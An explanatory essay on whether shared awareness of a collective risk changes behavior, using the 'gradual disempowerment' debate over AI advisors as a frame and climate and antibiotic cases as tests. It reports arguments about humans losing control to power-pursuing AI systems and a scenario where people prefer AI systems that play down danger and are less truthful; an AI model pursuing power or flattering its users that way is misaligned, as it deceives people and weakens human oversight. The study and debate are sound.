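# Whether shared awareness of a collective risk changes behavior: climate, antibiotics, overfishing and the case for AI advisors

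## The claim that AI advisors would warn us in time

A collective risk is a harm that many actors cause together and none can prevent alone. Carbon dioxide warms the climate wherever it comes from, each course of antibiotics favors the bacteria that survive it, and a boat that overfishes leaves less for the whole fleet. Governments and campaigners often respond by informing people, expecting that those who understand the harm will stop adding to it. Sometimes they do, but in other cases the harm keeps growing even after a society reaches shared awareness, meaning that nearly every actor knows of the risk, whether or not each knows that the others know.

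Since 2025, researchers who study AI risks have debated a new version of the expectation that shared awareness of a danger changes behavior. Some fear that people will gradually lose influence over their societies as AI systems take over human work and decisions. Others reply that people with loyal AI advisors would hear about the danger early and change course. This reply assumes that people act on warnings, and past collective risks offer a way to test that assumption.

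### A slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept at the center of the debate. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in them step by step. It requires neither a takeover nor an AI that seeks power, whereas most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden loss of control, in which a very capable system outmaneuvers the people around it. A version of the paper also appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

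The argument is that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers who earn. This need is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Once machines do the work more cheaply, the systems will need people less and have much less reason to treat them well. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to ensure its citizens have a say.

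Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs. But companies that gain from replacing workers will have money to shape policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy will bring them more. Managers and politicians who resist lose ground to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be worldwide and permanent. They think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, because people need a great deal of land, energy and other resources to flourish, and machines could use those resources for something else.

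David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that life would probably get better for the average person at first, with cheap goods and excellent services. He expected the frightening phase to begin only after the machine economy had doubled many times and some basic resource, perhaps land or power, had become scarce again, so that people had to compete with machines for it. To act on an early warning, people would therefore have to give up visible gains to avoid a danger that had not yet appeared.

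### The argument from honest advisors

The paper drew a long discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Ryan Greenblatt, one of those researchers, raised an objection there that a co-author admitted the paper had not directly addressed. The objection assumes that developers have learned to build AI systems that reliably try to do what their principal, the person or organization they act for or advise, wants. An intent-aligned advisor is such a system that also advises its principal honestly. Participants in the discussion call this "single-single alignment" because it ties one AI to one person, and it implies no loyalty to anyone else.

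Greenblatt's first premise is that people will ask their AI advisors where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead. He finds it very hard to believe that powerful people would fail to ask. Shareholders, board members and officials care a lot about whether they would lose their positions in a change of structure.

The advisors must also be able to foresee the result, and they must report it. Assuming they are aligned covers honest reporting but not foresight, so Greenblatt specifies that they are also wise. A critic in the discussion thought this assumption too generous, since companies may build systems that excel at paid work but lack whatever it takes to understand slow changes in a whole society.

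The last premises are that people who learn that a structure ends in total human disempowerment will choose a different one, and that they will be able to, because people own and control the organizations involved and can vote to change them. The argument also assumes that if a few organizations go astray anyway, the rest of the world can see it and use the courts.

Greenblatt himself noted, in parentheses, that problems requiring coordination to resolve might be an exception. The exception is large, because competition drives nearly every step of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

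Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the argument survives, because he doubts that much coordination is necessary. He thinks each person's wish to keep power would be enough. Every shareholder wants to stay in control and votes accordingly, without first needing a treaty with the others. This draws on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever plan an AI system might follow to gain long-term influence, people with equally capable aligned systems can copy it and keep their share. Greenblatt grants that people could conceivably seek power separately and do one another so much damage that they all end up with almost nothing. But he sees no plausible account of how this would happen, and he does not think the paper gives one.

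*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, contains a second version of the argument, about leaders. A few dozen people control the dominant states and the leading AI companies. If alignment works, they can have truthful assistants that tell them their present course ends in catastrophe. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to keep it. The notes include an explicit guess that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

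This version protects a small group. Most people could still lose their influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs, an outcome Greenblatt also considers plausible. The argument therefore gives much less reason to hope that advisors will preserve ordinary citizens' influence than its first statement suggests. Greenblatt's own remedy would do more for ordinary citizens. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposed that governments compel AI developers to let outside firms adapt their models, so that users could choose among competing providers of alignment. He believed that aligned representatives who helped people use the power they already have would mostly resolve the problem.

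### What a private warning leaves out

Greenblatt's reservation about coordination covers two importantly different situations, which a small example can separate. Suppose ten rival companies each decide whether to keep people in charge of their main decisions. Doing so is slower and costs a company 5 units of profit. Each company that keeps people in charge also makes society a little safer, which is worth 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself.

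| Other companies that hold back | Result for a company that holds back | Result for a company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

A company ends up 4 units better off by not holding back, whatever the others do. But if none of the ten holds back, each gets 0, when each could have had 5. A situation like this, in which everyone ends up worse off when each actor does what is best for itself, is called a social dilemma. A company that gains from others' restraint without holding back itself is free-riding. If all nine of its rivals hold back, it gets 9 units.

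Suppose instead that society becomes safer only if all ten companies hold back, in which case each gains 10 units, while the cost of holding back stays at 5. A company that expects the other nine to hold back does best to join them, since it gets 5 instead of 0. If it expects even one to defect, it does best to save its money. This is a coordination problem, in which each actor would hold back if enough others did.

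In a coordination problem, each actor's beliefs about the others matter a great deal. Imagine that every company's advisor privately explains the danger to its own principal, and that all ten principals believe it. They are then all aware of the danger, but each knows only of its own warning. Suppose each principal gives every rival an independent 90% chance of having been warned and holding back. The chance that all nine rivals hold back is then 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A principal that holds back loses 5 units for certain and gains 10 only if all nine rivals do the same, which is an expected loss of about 1.1 units, so none of the ten holds back even though they all believe the warning.

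The companies still lack common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can create it, but a private warning cannot. With common knowledge of the danger, each company can at least rule out that a rival will defect out of ignorance, though it may still worry that the rival will defect out of fear. In the social dilemma shown in the table, even common knowledge would achieve nothing by itself, because a company certain of its rivals' restraint would still gain 4 units by defecting.

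If holding back cost a company less than 1 unit, its own share of the added safety would cover the expense, and it would hold back even if no other company did. A private warning would then be enough. In these terms, Greenblatt's further claim that self-interest suffices without coordination amounts to a claim that keeping humans in control will be cheap.

### Replies

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion denied this. They imagined two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, of which only the more powerful at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. The participant predicted that A would survive, but its humans would no longer be in power. On this view, even asking for advice is a handicap, because a team whose AI can simulate a meeting in seconds will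 beat a team that waits hours or weeks for people to think.

Greenblatt questioned the winner-takes-all rule and then reworked the model with numbers. He assumed that B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with each value equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, then defer to its humans about how to use what it gains. Deferring barely lowers B's chances, so B wins nearly half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B spends a month on safety work, which he gives a 50% chance of success. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead and the work succeeds, a probability of 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six.

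That is a threefold loss, but he thinks it happens only once, after which B's systems help to keep B's people in charge. His opponent expects the losses to continue, because checking that a system is trustworthy will keep taking a lot of resources and rivals who skip the check will always move faster. The model cannot settle this, because its result depends on how much B must give up to stay in control, which both sides assume. Greenblatt adds that if B fails in this way, the cause is misaligned AI and a careless rival, and gradual disempowerment in the paper's sense has little to do with it.

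Another reply, from a critic on the paper's side of the debate, is that the people who receive the warning, such as chief executives and prime ministers, seldom direct their institutions freely. They get status and money in return for serving the institution's goals, whether growth or state power, and mostly do so sincerely. The same critic asked who the "we" is in the claim that we will do something else, and pointed out that current AI systems are hardly aligned with individual users. An advisor that obeys the law and answers to official overseers might diagnose the problem correctly but decline to help its user with any remedy that would unsettle the government.

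Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in the loop and then fail to deliver because of competition with other states, so voters will choose the same promise at the next election, with no more effect than before. He compared today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections and could see what was happening, but still missed most of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer while the country grew much richer. The comparison shows that foresight and a strong starting position may not be enough to secure a large share of new wealth, but it is not an example of collective harm, since the country as a whole gained.

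Critics cited climate change as a case in which people know about a risk and fail to act together. One of them compared the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to the statements of an oracle, arguing that anyone can read about the consequences and the world's response is still too small. The critic's opponent replied that the reports are less gloomy than this implies, and asked how the world could have become so prosperous if coordination were that hard. His question is fair, and a single example cannot answer it. But the comparison is stronger than its critics noticed, because the climate reports are public, so governments know that other governments have read them. A private advisor would provide less of this shared knowledge.

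Some doubts concern whether people want the warning at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, despite its general skepticism, describes a scenario in which most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, hear others' warnings as an attack on their status, and ignore careful studies showing that their own systems are less truthful. A minority keeps truthful advisors, but it shrinks. Another participant in the forum discussion stated the general principle as a conservation law: an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom that they lack. One answer, based on Christiano's idea, is that people who do listen keep their share of influence, so humanity suffers a one-time loss. But this fails for problems in which everyone's conduct matters. If half of the relevant decision makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty against lax oversight of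 AI and the other half find the idea stupid, the race continues.

The advisors may also be unequal. A citizen with a modest model would face a government or corporation with thousands of better ones, and the citizen's advisor might lose the argument.

Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats coordination as the decisive obstacle. Mowshowitz asks how nations and companies that cannot agree to pause the development of AI could agree to limit its use, which he considers far harder. In the comments, a co-author of the paper narrowed the disagreement with Greenblatt to the claim that even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favor, though he was not certain of this. He thought the answer depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several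 small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, but they might also compete to lock in threats before the others could, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated settlement for fear that it would eventually disempower them.

Duvenaud has conceded to Greenblatt that agents aligned to one person or organization will at some point start working on the problem for their principals. So the two sides agree that loyal advisors would notice the danger and warn of it, but they disagree about what would happen next.

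### Four questions for past cases

No society has had capable AI advisors, but there are many examples of collective harms that nearly everyone involved knew about. These cases can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

- Who knew of the harm, and did they know that the others knew? Without broad knowledge, a case reveals nothing about warnings, because ignorance would explain the inaction.
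- What did an actor lose by holding back alone? In the example of the ten companies this was the gap between the 5 units of cost and the 1 unit of benefit, and its size decides whether self-interest can do the work Greenblatt assigns to it.
- What changed behavior, when behavior changed? A warning often arrives together with a law, a price or a cheap substitute, and it is easy to credit the warning with what the others achieved.
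- What was left unchanged? People may report concern, or cut back on one small thing, while the total harm continues to grow.

The questions don't cover what an advisor might do besides warn, such as negotiate with other advisors, but they do show how much a warning alone can accomplish.

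## Climate change: widespread concern and record emissions

Climate change, which Greenblatt's critics cited against him, is a good first case because the records are long. Pollsters have asked about it for well over a decade, and scientists publish a new estimate of global emissions every year.

### What people report in surveys

The United Nations Development Programme ran its Peoples' Climate Vote in rich and poor countries in 2024. A large majority of respondents wanted their government to do more about climate change, and most said they were more worried about it than a year earlier. The first edition, in 2021, also found widespread alarm. But its respondents were recruited through mobile phone games and answered different questions, so the two editions cannot show whether concern rose in between.

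Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, measures change better because it has repeatedly asked people whether climate change is a major threat to their country. The share who said it was grew in many wealthy countries during the 2010s, but shrank in many of them between 2022 and 2025. Similarly, in surveys by the polling company Ipsos, fewer people in 2025 than in 2021 agreed that individuals who do nothing now are failing future generations. In the United States, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities sort the public into six groups by attitude to global warming. The most worried group, the Alarmed, grew for much of the 2010s but stopped growing after 2021.

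As of 2025, concern was still widespread, but in much of the rich world it was no longer rising, and in some countries it had fallen. Answering a poll also requires no sacrifice, and a person who calls climate change a major threat may still refuse to pay more for fuel.

The public comes close to shared awareness of climate change, although people tend to underestimate how much others care. Governments have gone further, because their delegates approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, in the same room. If a lack of common knowledge were the main obstacle to cutting emissions, governments should have overcome it decades ago.

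### Emissions over the same years

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, estimates how much carbon dioxide people release each year. Most of it is fossil carbon dioxide, which comes from burning coal, oil and gas and from making cement. The rest comes from changes in land use, such as clearing forests and draining peat. According to the project's *New figures confirm* (2025), fossil emissions in 2025 were 10% higher than in 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and promised to keep warming well below 2°C.

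Growth in total emissions slowed to 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025, from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Part of the slowdown came from the land, where average emissions fell by about a fifth between the two decades. Fossil emissions still grew by 0.9% a year, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026).

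Fossil CO2 emissions probably fell in 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes, 0.4% less than in 2025. The researchers made the estimate before the year ended, and their range runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise.

Total emissions nevertheless reached a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion, because emissions from land use rose. A strong El Niño, the warm phase of a natural climate cycle in the Pacific, had dried out Southeast Asia, where peat fires and damage to forests released more carbon dioxide. Land-use emissions are harder to estimate than fossil ones, which makes the record less certain. Carbon Brief calculated that if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen slightly, to about 42.6 billion tonnes, which is still close to the highest ever.

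The regional figures differ widely. The changes in this table come from the Global Carbon Project, and the shares come from *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

| Region | Share of world fossil emissions | Projected change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | −0.9% |
| United States | 13% | −1.3% |
| India | 8% | +4.4% |
| European Union | 6% | −1.5% |
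| Japan | 2.5% | −1.0% |
| Rest of the world | 38% | −0.7% |

India's increase alone adds about 0.35% to the world's fossil emissions, which is more than the American and European decreases together take away.

### What an oil shock did that concern had not

The war in Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, an important shipping route for oil, and fuel prices rose around the world. Oil emissions fell by 1.9% in 2026 and gas emissions by 0.3%, while coal emissions rose by 0.6%. Glen Peters, one of the scientists who prepared the estimate, told the Associated Press that the timing and the type of fuel made it clear that the war caused the drop. He said a gradual move to clean energy would make oil emissions climb slowly to a peak and then slowly decline, but instead they were rising and then dropped abruptly (La Nación, *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran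 war*, 2026).

The Global Carbon Project's own announcement attributes the fall in emissions to solar and wind power as well as the war. A rough calculation shows why both matter. CSIRO reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles avoided about 0.5 billion tonnes of emissions in 2026, or two-thirds of what rising energy demand would otherwise have added. Demand would therefore have added about 0.75 billion tonnes, and clean technology alone would have left an increase of 0.25 billion. Emissions fell by about 0.15 billion, so the oil shock and other factors must account for the remaining 0.4 billion. Without the growth in clean technology, emissions would have risen despite the war.

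Greater awareness is a poor explanation for the sudden drop. Nothing suggests that people learned much about the climate in 2026 that they hadn't known in 2025, and concern in wealthy countries had been slipping. The price of fuel, however, had risen a great deal. In India and Japan, where governments fix the price of petrol and diesel, drivers did not face the higher price, and CSIRO reports no resulting drop in emissions from road transport in either country. Other uses of oil did decline in India, and oil use in Japan's petrochemical industry fell sharply for a short time. This comparison covers two countries and has no formal control group, and physical shortages may have mattered as well as prices. Still, it is what one would expect if drivers respond much more to the cost of fuel than to what they know about carbon dioxide.

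Some European governments also acted to hold diesel prices down. Their voters tell pollsters that climate change is a serious threat, but the governments evidently judged that expensive fuel would trouble voters more.

Whether a high fuel price reduces emissions depends on which fuel becomes expensive. In the United States in 2025, higher natural gas prices led power companies to burn more coal, which releases more carbon dioxide for the same amount of electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the additional emissions at more than 75 million tonnes.

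The emissions cuts that shocks cause can also be temporary. Fossil emissions fell by 1.5% in the financial crisis of 2009 and by 5.7% in the COVID-19 pandemic of 2020, but recovered both times. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, expects another rebound once the oil tensions ease. Malte Meinshausen of the University of Melbourne points out that oil producers outside the blockade have made large windfall profits, which will help them look for more oil. A carbon tax would work differently because it lasts, applies to coal as well as oil, and raises money for the government. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute in Germany is more hopeful about the current shock, because drivers who switch to electric cars are unlikely to switch back. He thinks global emissions are at or near their peak.

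### Eleven messages in 63 countries

A large experiment can show how a warning affects the person who receives it, which surveys and emissions totals cannot. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) worked in 63 countries to test eleven short online messages and exercises based on the ideas that behavioral scientists had proposed as most promising. One stated the scientific consensus, another gave participants frightening facts about the consequences of climate change, a third asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future, and a fourth asked them to consider how climate change already affected where they lived. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the eleven or to a comparison group that received none.

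The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants reported how strongly they believed in climate change and whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and they decided whether to share a climate message on social media. For the fourth, they could do the tedious task of searching screens of numbers for those that fitted a rule, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each screen they completed.

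Several of the messages raised belief and support for policy, but only slightly. The exercise about local effects raised belief the most, and the letter to a future reader raised policy support the most. Willingness to share rose considerably more, and the frightening message increased it the most. None of the eleven messages made people plant more trees, and several made them plant fewer. Most of the gains came from people who already accepted that climate change was real.

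Fatigue is one likely reason for the drop in tree planting, since people who had just written a letter or read a long text had already given up some of their time. This would make the decline less worrying, but it would not explain why none of the messages increased planting. Many participants in the comparison group were already willing to plant trees, though, which left less room for an increase. The experiment also measured only the effect of a single exposure and could not observe what participants later bought or how they voted.

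The small gain in policy support could matter more than the tree-planting result. A few more voters for a carbon tax might help a government pass one, and the tax would change the behavior of people who never saw the message. So the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that warnings lead people directly to make private sacrifices, but only weak evidence against the idea that warnings work through politics.

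### Policies that came before large cuts

Most of the many climate policies that governments have tried have not led to a large, abrupt fall in emissions. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) searched two decades of data from countries on six continents for sudden drops that trends in comparable countries could not explain. They then checked which policies had come into force around the time of each drop. This order guards against the common mistake of starting with a celebrated policy and looking for evidence that it worked.

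Large drops in emissions were rare compared with the number of policies. Where they occurred, governments had usually combined several measures, often including a price on emissions. Bans and subsidies seldom achieved much on their own, while taxes sometimes did. Britain, for example, backed its plan to close coal power stations with a minimum carbon price, which made coal more expensive to burn well before the closing date.

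The method detects sudden drops in emissions, so it will miss policies that lower emissions slowly or make a technology cheaper for the whole world.

The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report 2026* is broader, covering more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. According to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026), policies for the electricity sector lowered its emissions by an average of 9% compared with what they would have been otherwise, while carbon taxes, tradable emission permits and other economic measures lowered emissions by 5% to 13% in the sectors studied. UNEP cautions that the evidence comes from particular countries and periods. Emissions can also rise despite a 9% reduction against a baseline, if the baseline rises fast enough.

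These effects are real but modest, and they come from measures that changed the cost of polluting or what the law allowed. Public information campaigns do not appear among the leading explanations.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a plan for its emissions, but the country chooses its own target and faces no formal penalty for missing or abandoning it. The targets are therefore non-binding pledges.

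Governments' climate pledges fall far short of the cuts needed. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP calculated that if governments fully carried out their pledges, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 5% to 8% by 2030 and by 11% to 15% by 2035, compared with 2025. UNEP now considers a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. To minimize the overshoot and return to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035.

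The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. The pledges would reduce that to between 50 and 52 billion by 2035, and UNEP's path would reduce it to 32 billion. That 45% cut would require emissions to fall by nearly 6% every year for ten years, roughly as much as fossil emissions fell during the pandemic.

A separate estimate by the UN's climate secretariat gives an even larger shortfall. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the plans of 154 countries would together cut emissions by 6% by 2035, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%. The two results differ partly because the secretariat measures from 2019 instead of 2025, covers only countries with 71% of the world's emissions, and compares the pledges with a stricter emissions path.

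Governments do not always keep even these pledges. UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8°C this century under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts. The gap between pledges and policies appeared to shrink in 2026, mainly because the United States had left the agreement and UNEP no longer counted its pledge. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who summarized the report in an online thread, added that the countries on track to meet their targets had typically chosen weak ones. Some of these countries would emit less than their targets allow even if current trends continued.

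Incentives help explain this. Japan produces 2.5% of the world's fossil emissions. If it eliminated them, it would bear the entire cost, while other countries would receive nearly all of the benefit. India's emissions alone, growing at their past-decade average of 3.5% a year, would add back the same amount in about eight years. India emits much less per person than Japan and has good reasons to want more energy. But a Japanese minister who considers only Japan's interest can see that cutting emissions costs the country more than it returns, whatever other countries do. This is a social dilemma like that of the ten companies. Pledges show a similar weakness in controlled experiments where groups make them before contributing money.

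### How concern might have helped anyway

Emissions did fall in many places. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing, compared with 22 in the decade before. These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. From 2019 to 2025 the number rises to 59, though some of those declines are too small to be sure of. The IEA estimates that the spread of clean technology since 2019 avoided around 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 8% of energy-related emissions. Half of that came from solar panels.

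One could argue that warnings deserve part of the credit for this success, because concerned voters elected governments that subsidized clean energy, the subsidies made it cheap, and other countries then bought it to save money. The last step fits what happened. Once solar power costs less than coal, a country gains by using it even if no other country does, so that choice no longer poses a dilemma.

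The evidence for the middle step is good. In 2000 a German coalition that included the Green Party passed a law guaranteeing solar power producers a high price for twenty years. Demand for panels soared, manufacturers, many of them in China, expanded, and costs fell. Gregory Nemet's history *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) gives the German subsidies a central role, alongside American research and Chinese manufacturing.

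The evidence that widespread concern leads to policy is weaker. *Public opinion and environmental policy output* (Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward, 2017) found that European governments adopted more renewable energy policies after the public began giving the environment a higher priority. But the paper counted policies, which doesn't measure how much each one reduced emissions. A third factor, such as a strong green movement, could also have shifted both opinion and law. The Greens were a small party that needed a place in a coalition, and they owed their influence more to committed supporters than to mild concern among the majority.

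Public concern about climate change was not always necessary for limiting emissions, either. After the 1973 oil crisis, France built dozens of nuclear reactors to reduce its dependence on imported oil, and its emissions fell as a side effect, before most people had heard of global warming. China now accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles. Its government does not face national elections, and it has industrial and security reasons to want its own energy supply. In the United States, the government left the Paris Agreement twice even though most people were worried about climate change.

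Comparing countries with similar incomes and energy resources but different levels of concern could properly test the claim. The polls offer little help with this, because large majorities in most countries want more action, whether emissions there are falling or rising. Germany provides the stronger case for warnings, but it depends on a government that could spend its citizens' money on an expensive technology for years. Even then, solar power became one of the largest sources of avoided emissions only about two decades after the law passed.

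## Antibiotic resistance: awareness campaigns compared with feedback, defaults and payments

Antibiotics should be an easier test of warnings than climate policy, which asks people to give up things they value. Antibiotics kill bacteria but do nothing against the viruses behind colds, flu and most sore throats, so a patient with a cold loses nothing of medical value when a doctor refuses to prescribe one. Governments have campaigned against such prescriptions for more than two decades, and researchers have run randomized trials that counted what doctors actually prescribed.

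### How one prescription adds to resistance

A few of the bacteria in a human body may carry a mutation or a gene that lets them survive a particular antibiotic. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply in their place. This happens among the harmless bacteria of the gut and skin as well as those that cause the illness. Bacteria can also pass copies of resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species, so a harmless strain can make a dangerous one resistant. People then carry the resistant strains into homes, hospitals and other countries.

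A patient who takes an antibiotic gets whatever benefit it brings, while the harm from resistance falls on everyone who may later catch a resistant infection. Klein, Impalli and colleagues (2024), in *Global trends in antibiotic consumption during 2016–2023 and future projections through 2030*, estimated that the world used 49.3 billion defined daily doses in 2023. A defined daily dose is the standard amount of a drug that an adult takes in a day, so a week's course is about one seven-billionth of that year's use. Patients bear somewhat more of the harm than this fraction suggests, because someone who has just taken an antibiotic is more likely to carry resistant bacteria for a while, but their personal reason for restraint is still weak.

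Doctors often cannot tell during a short appointment whether a chest infection is bacterial. Prescribing guards against the rare case that turns serious, and it ends the appointment on good terms. The review *Prevention of antibiotic resistance* cites figures from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that nine in ten general practitioners feel pressure to prescribe antibiotics, and that 97% of patients who ask for them get them. A doctor who refuses loses time and goodwill whatever other doctors do, so prescribing is a social dilemma, though one in which each doctor gives up fairly little by refusing.

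### What doctors and governments know

Doctors learn about resistance in their training. The researchers who planned a large American trial argued in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* that most earlier efforts to reduce prescribing were based on the assumption that doctors did not know the guidelines. If doctors already know the guidelines, teaching them again may achieve little.

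Health ministries know about the problem too. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries had a plan for dealing with resistance in 2026, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% of countries reported having both the necessary money and a fully implemented plan. Governments also adopted a declaration on resistance at the United Nations in 2024, but *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that action lagged far behind it.

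Klein and colleagues estimate from sales data in 67 countries that global antibiotic use rose by 20.9% between 2016 and 2023. Use per person fell by 4.9% in high-income countries and rose by 18.6% in middle-income ones. The COVID-19 pandemic reduced use everywhere, probably because masks and distancing also prevented other respiratory infections, but use later rebounded. If policies do not change, Klein and colleagues project 75 billion doses in 2030, with a range of 60 to 90 billion.

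Some of this growth is welcome. In 2000, people in low- and middle-income countries took about a third as many antibiotics as people in rich ones, according to *Global antibiotic consumption and usage in humans, 2000–18*, and many patients there still die for lack of treatment. But the increase includes drugs that WHO asks doctors to use sparingly because bacteria become resistant to them more easily. Lower-middle-income countries now use more of these per person than rich countries do.

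Rich countries are also missing their own targets. The European Union aims to cut antibiotic consumption to 15.9 doses per 1,000 people a day by 2030. Its disease agency, ECDC, put the figure at 20.3 in 2024, 2% higher than in 2019. European health authorities had aimed for a 5% fall in infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, but these infections rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Common Bacteria Becoming Highly Resistant To 'last-resort' Antibiotics* (2026).

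Worldwide, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotics. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), an announcement by WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports a share of one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. Resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 for more than 40% of the antibiotics that WHO monitors. These numbers are rough because almost half of all countries sent no data in 2023, and where laboratories are scarce, doctors may test mainly patients whose treatment has already failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is.

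### National campaigns

France is the usual example of a successful campaign. In the early 2000s it used more antibiotics than any other country in Europe. In 2002 its national health insurer began a campaign with the slogan "Antibiotics are not automatic," which it repeated every winter with the aim of cutting prescriptions by 25%. Sabuncu, David and colleagues (2009), in *Significant Reduction of Antibiotic Use in the Community after a Nationwide Campaign*, analyzed more than 450 million prescriptions to see whether the campaign worked.

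Doctors wrote an average of 72.4 antibiotic prescriptions per 100 people per winter in the two winters before the campaign, and 56.6 in the winter of 2006–07. Because flu seasons vary in severity, the researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how many prescriptions doctors would have written without the campaign. Prescriptions were 26.5% below that estimate. They fell in all 22 regions, with the largest drops in several of the regions where doctors had prescribed the most.

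The campaign probably caused some of this. French consumption had not fallen significantly during the 1990s, but it dropped by almost a tenth in the campaign's first winter. It changed little in the summers, when the campaign was not running. The number of extra prescriptions that came with each extra flu case also fell by almost half.

But France had no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. Health authorities issued treatment guidelines, promoted a rapid test for bacterial throat infections, and sent trainers to talk to doctors one to one, as *Antimicrobial Stewardship* describes. Drug companies had few new antibiotics to advertise, and some neighboring countries ran their own campaigns. The timing also only partly fits the campaign. The campaign mainly targeted young children, but prescriptions for children under six barely changed in the first winter and took until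 the fifth to fall by 30%, while those for people over 15 dropped immediately. Sabuncu and colleagues accept that they cannot prove cause and effect, but believe the combination of measures worked because it made it easier for doctors to refuse antibiotics and for patients not to ask for them.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In Belgium, prescriptions fell after the first year of a national campaign, after adjusting for flu, but did not fall significantly after the second. In Sweden, antibiotic sales fell by about 20% between 1995 and 2004 under a program that included no public campaign. Sweden started from a much lower level than France, so the comparison is loose, but its experience shows that a country can cut prescribing substantially without warning the public. In England, household interviews before and after a 2008 poster campaign found little change in what people knew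 or did.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a small American experiment in which researchers gave doctors an educational module and then randomly assigned them to different combinations of computer prompts and feedback. For illnesses that never call for an antibiotic, the prescribing rate fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. This rate fell about as much whether or not a doctor had received any particular prompt or type of feedback, so judging them by a before-and-after comparison alone would have been misleading. Perhaps the module helped, or the doctors prescribed more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every doctor had taken the module and knew about the researchers.

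### The letter from England's chief medical officer

In the autumn of 2014, Sally Davies, the government's chief medical officer, wrote to about 800 GP practices in England to tell them that 80% of practices in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics per head than they did. Her letter also listed three simple ways to avoid unnecessary prescriptions. A similar number of practices, also among the heaviest prescribers in their areas, received no letter. Over the next six months, the practices that got the letter prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than the others. The Behavioural Insights Team, which worked on the trial, put the cost at 6 pence per prescription avoided.

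That winter the researchers randomly divided the same practices again and gave half of them leaflets and posters explaining to patients why using fewer antibiotics matters. Prescribing in those practices was no lower than in the rest.

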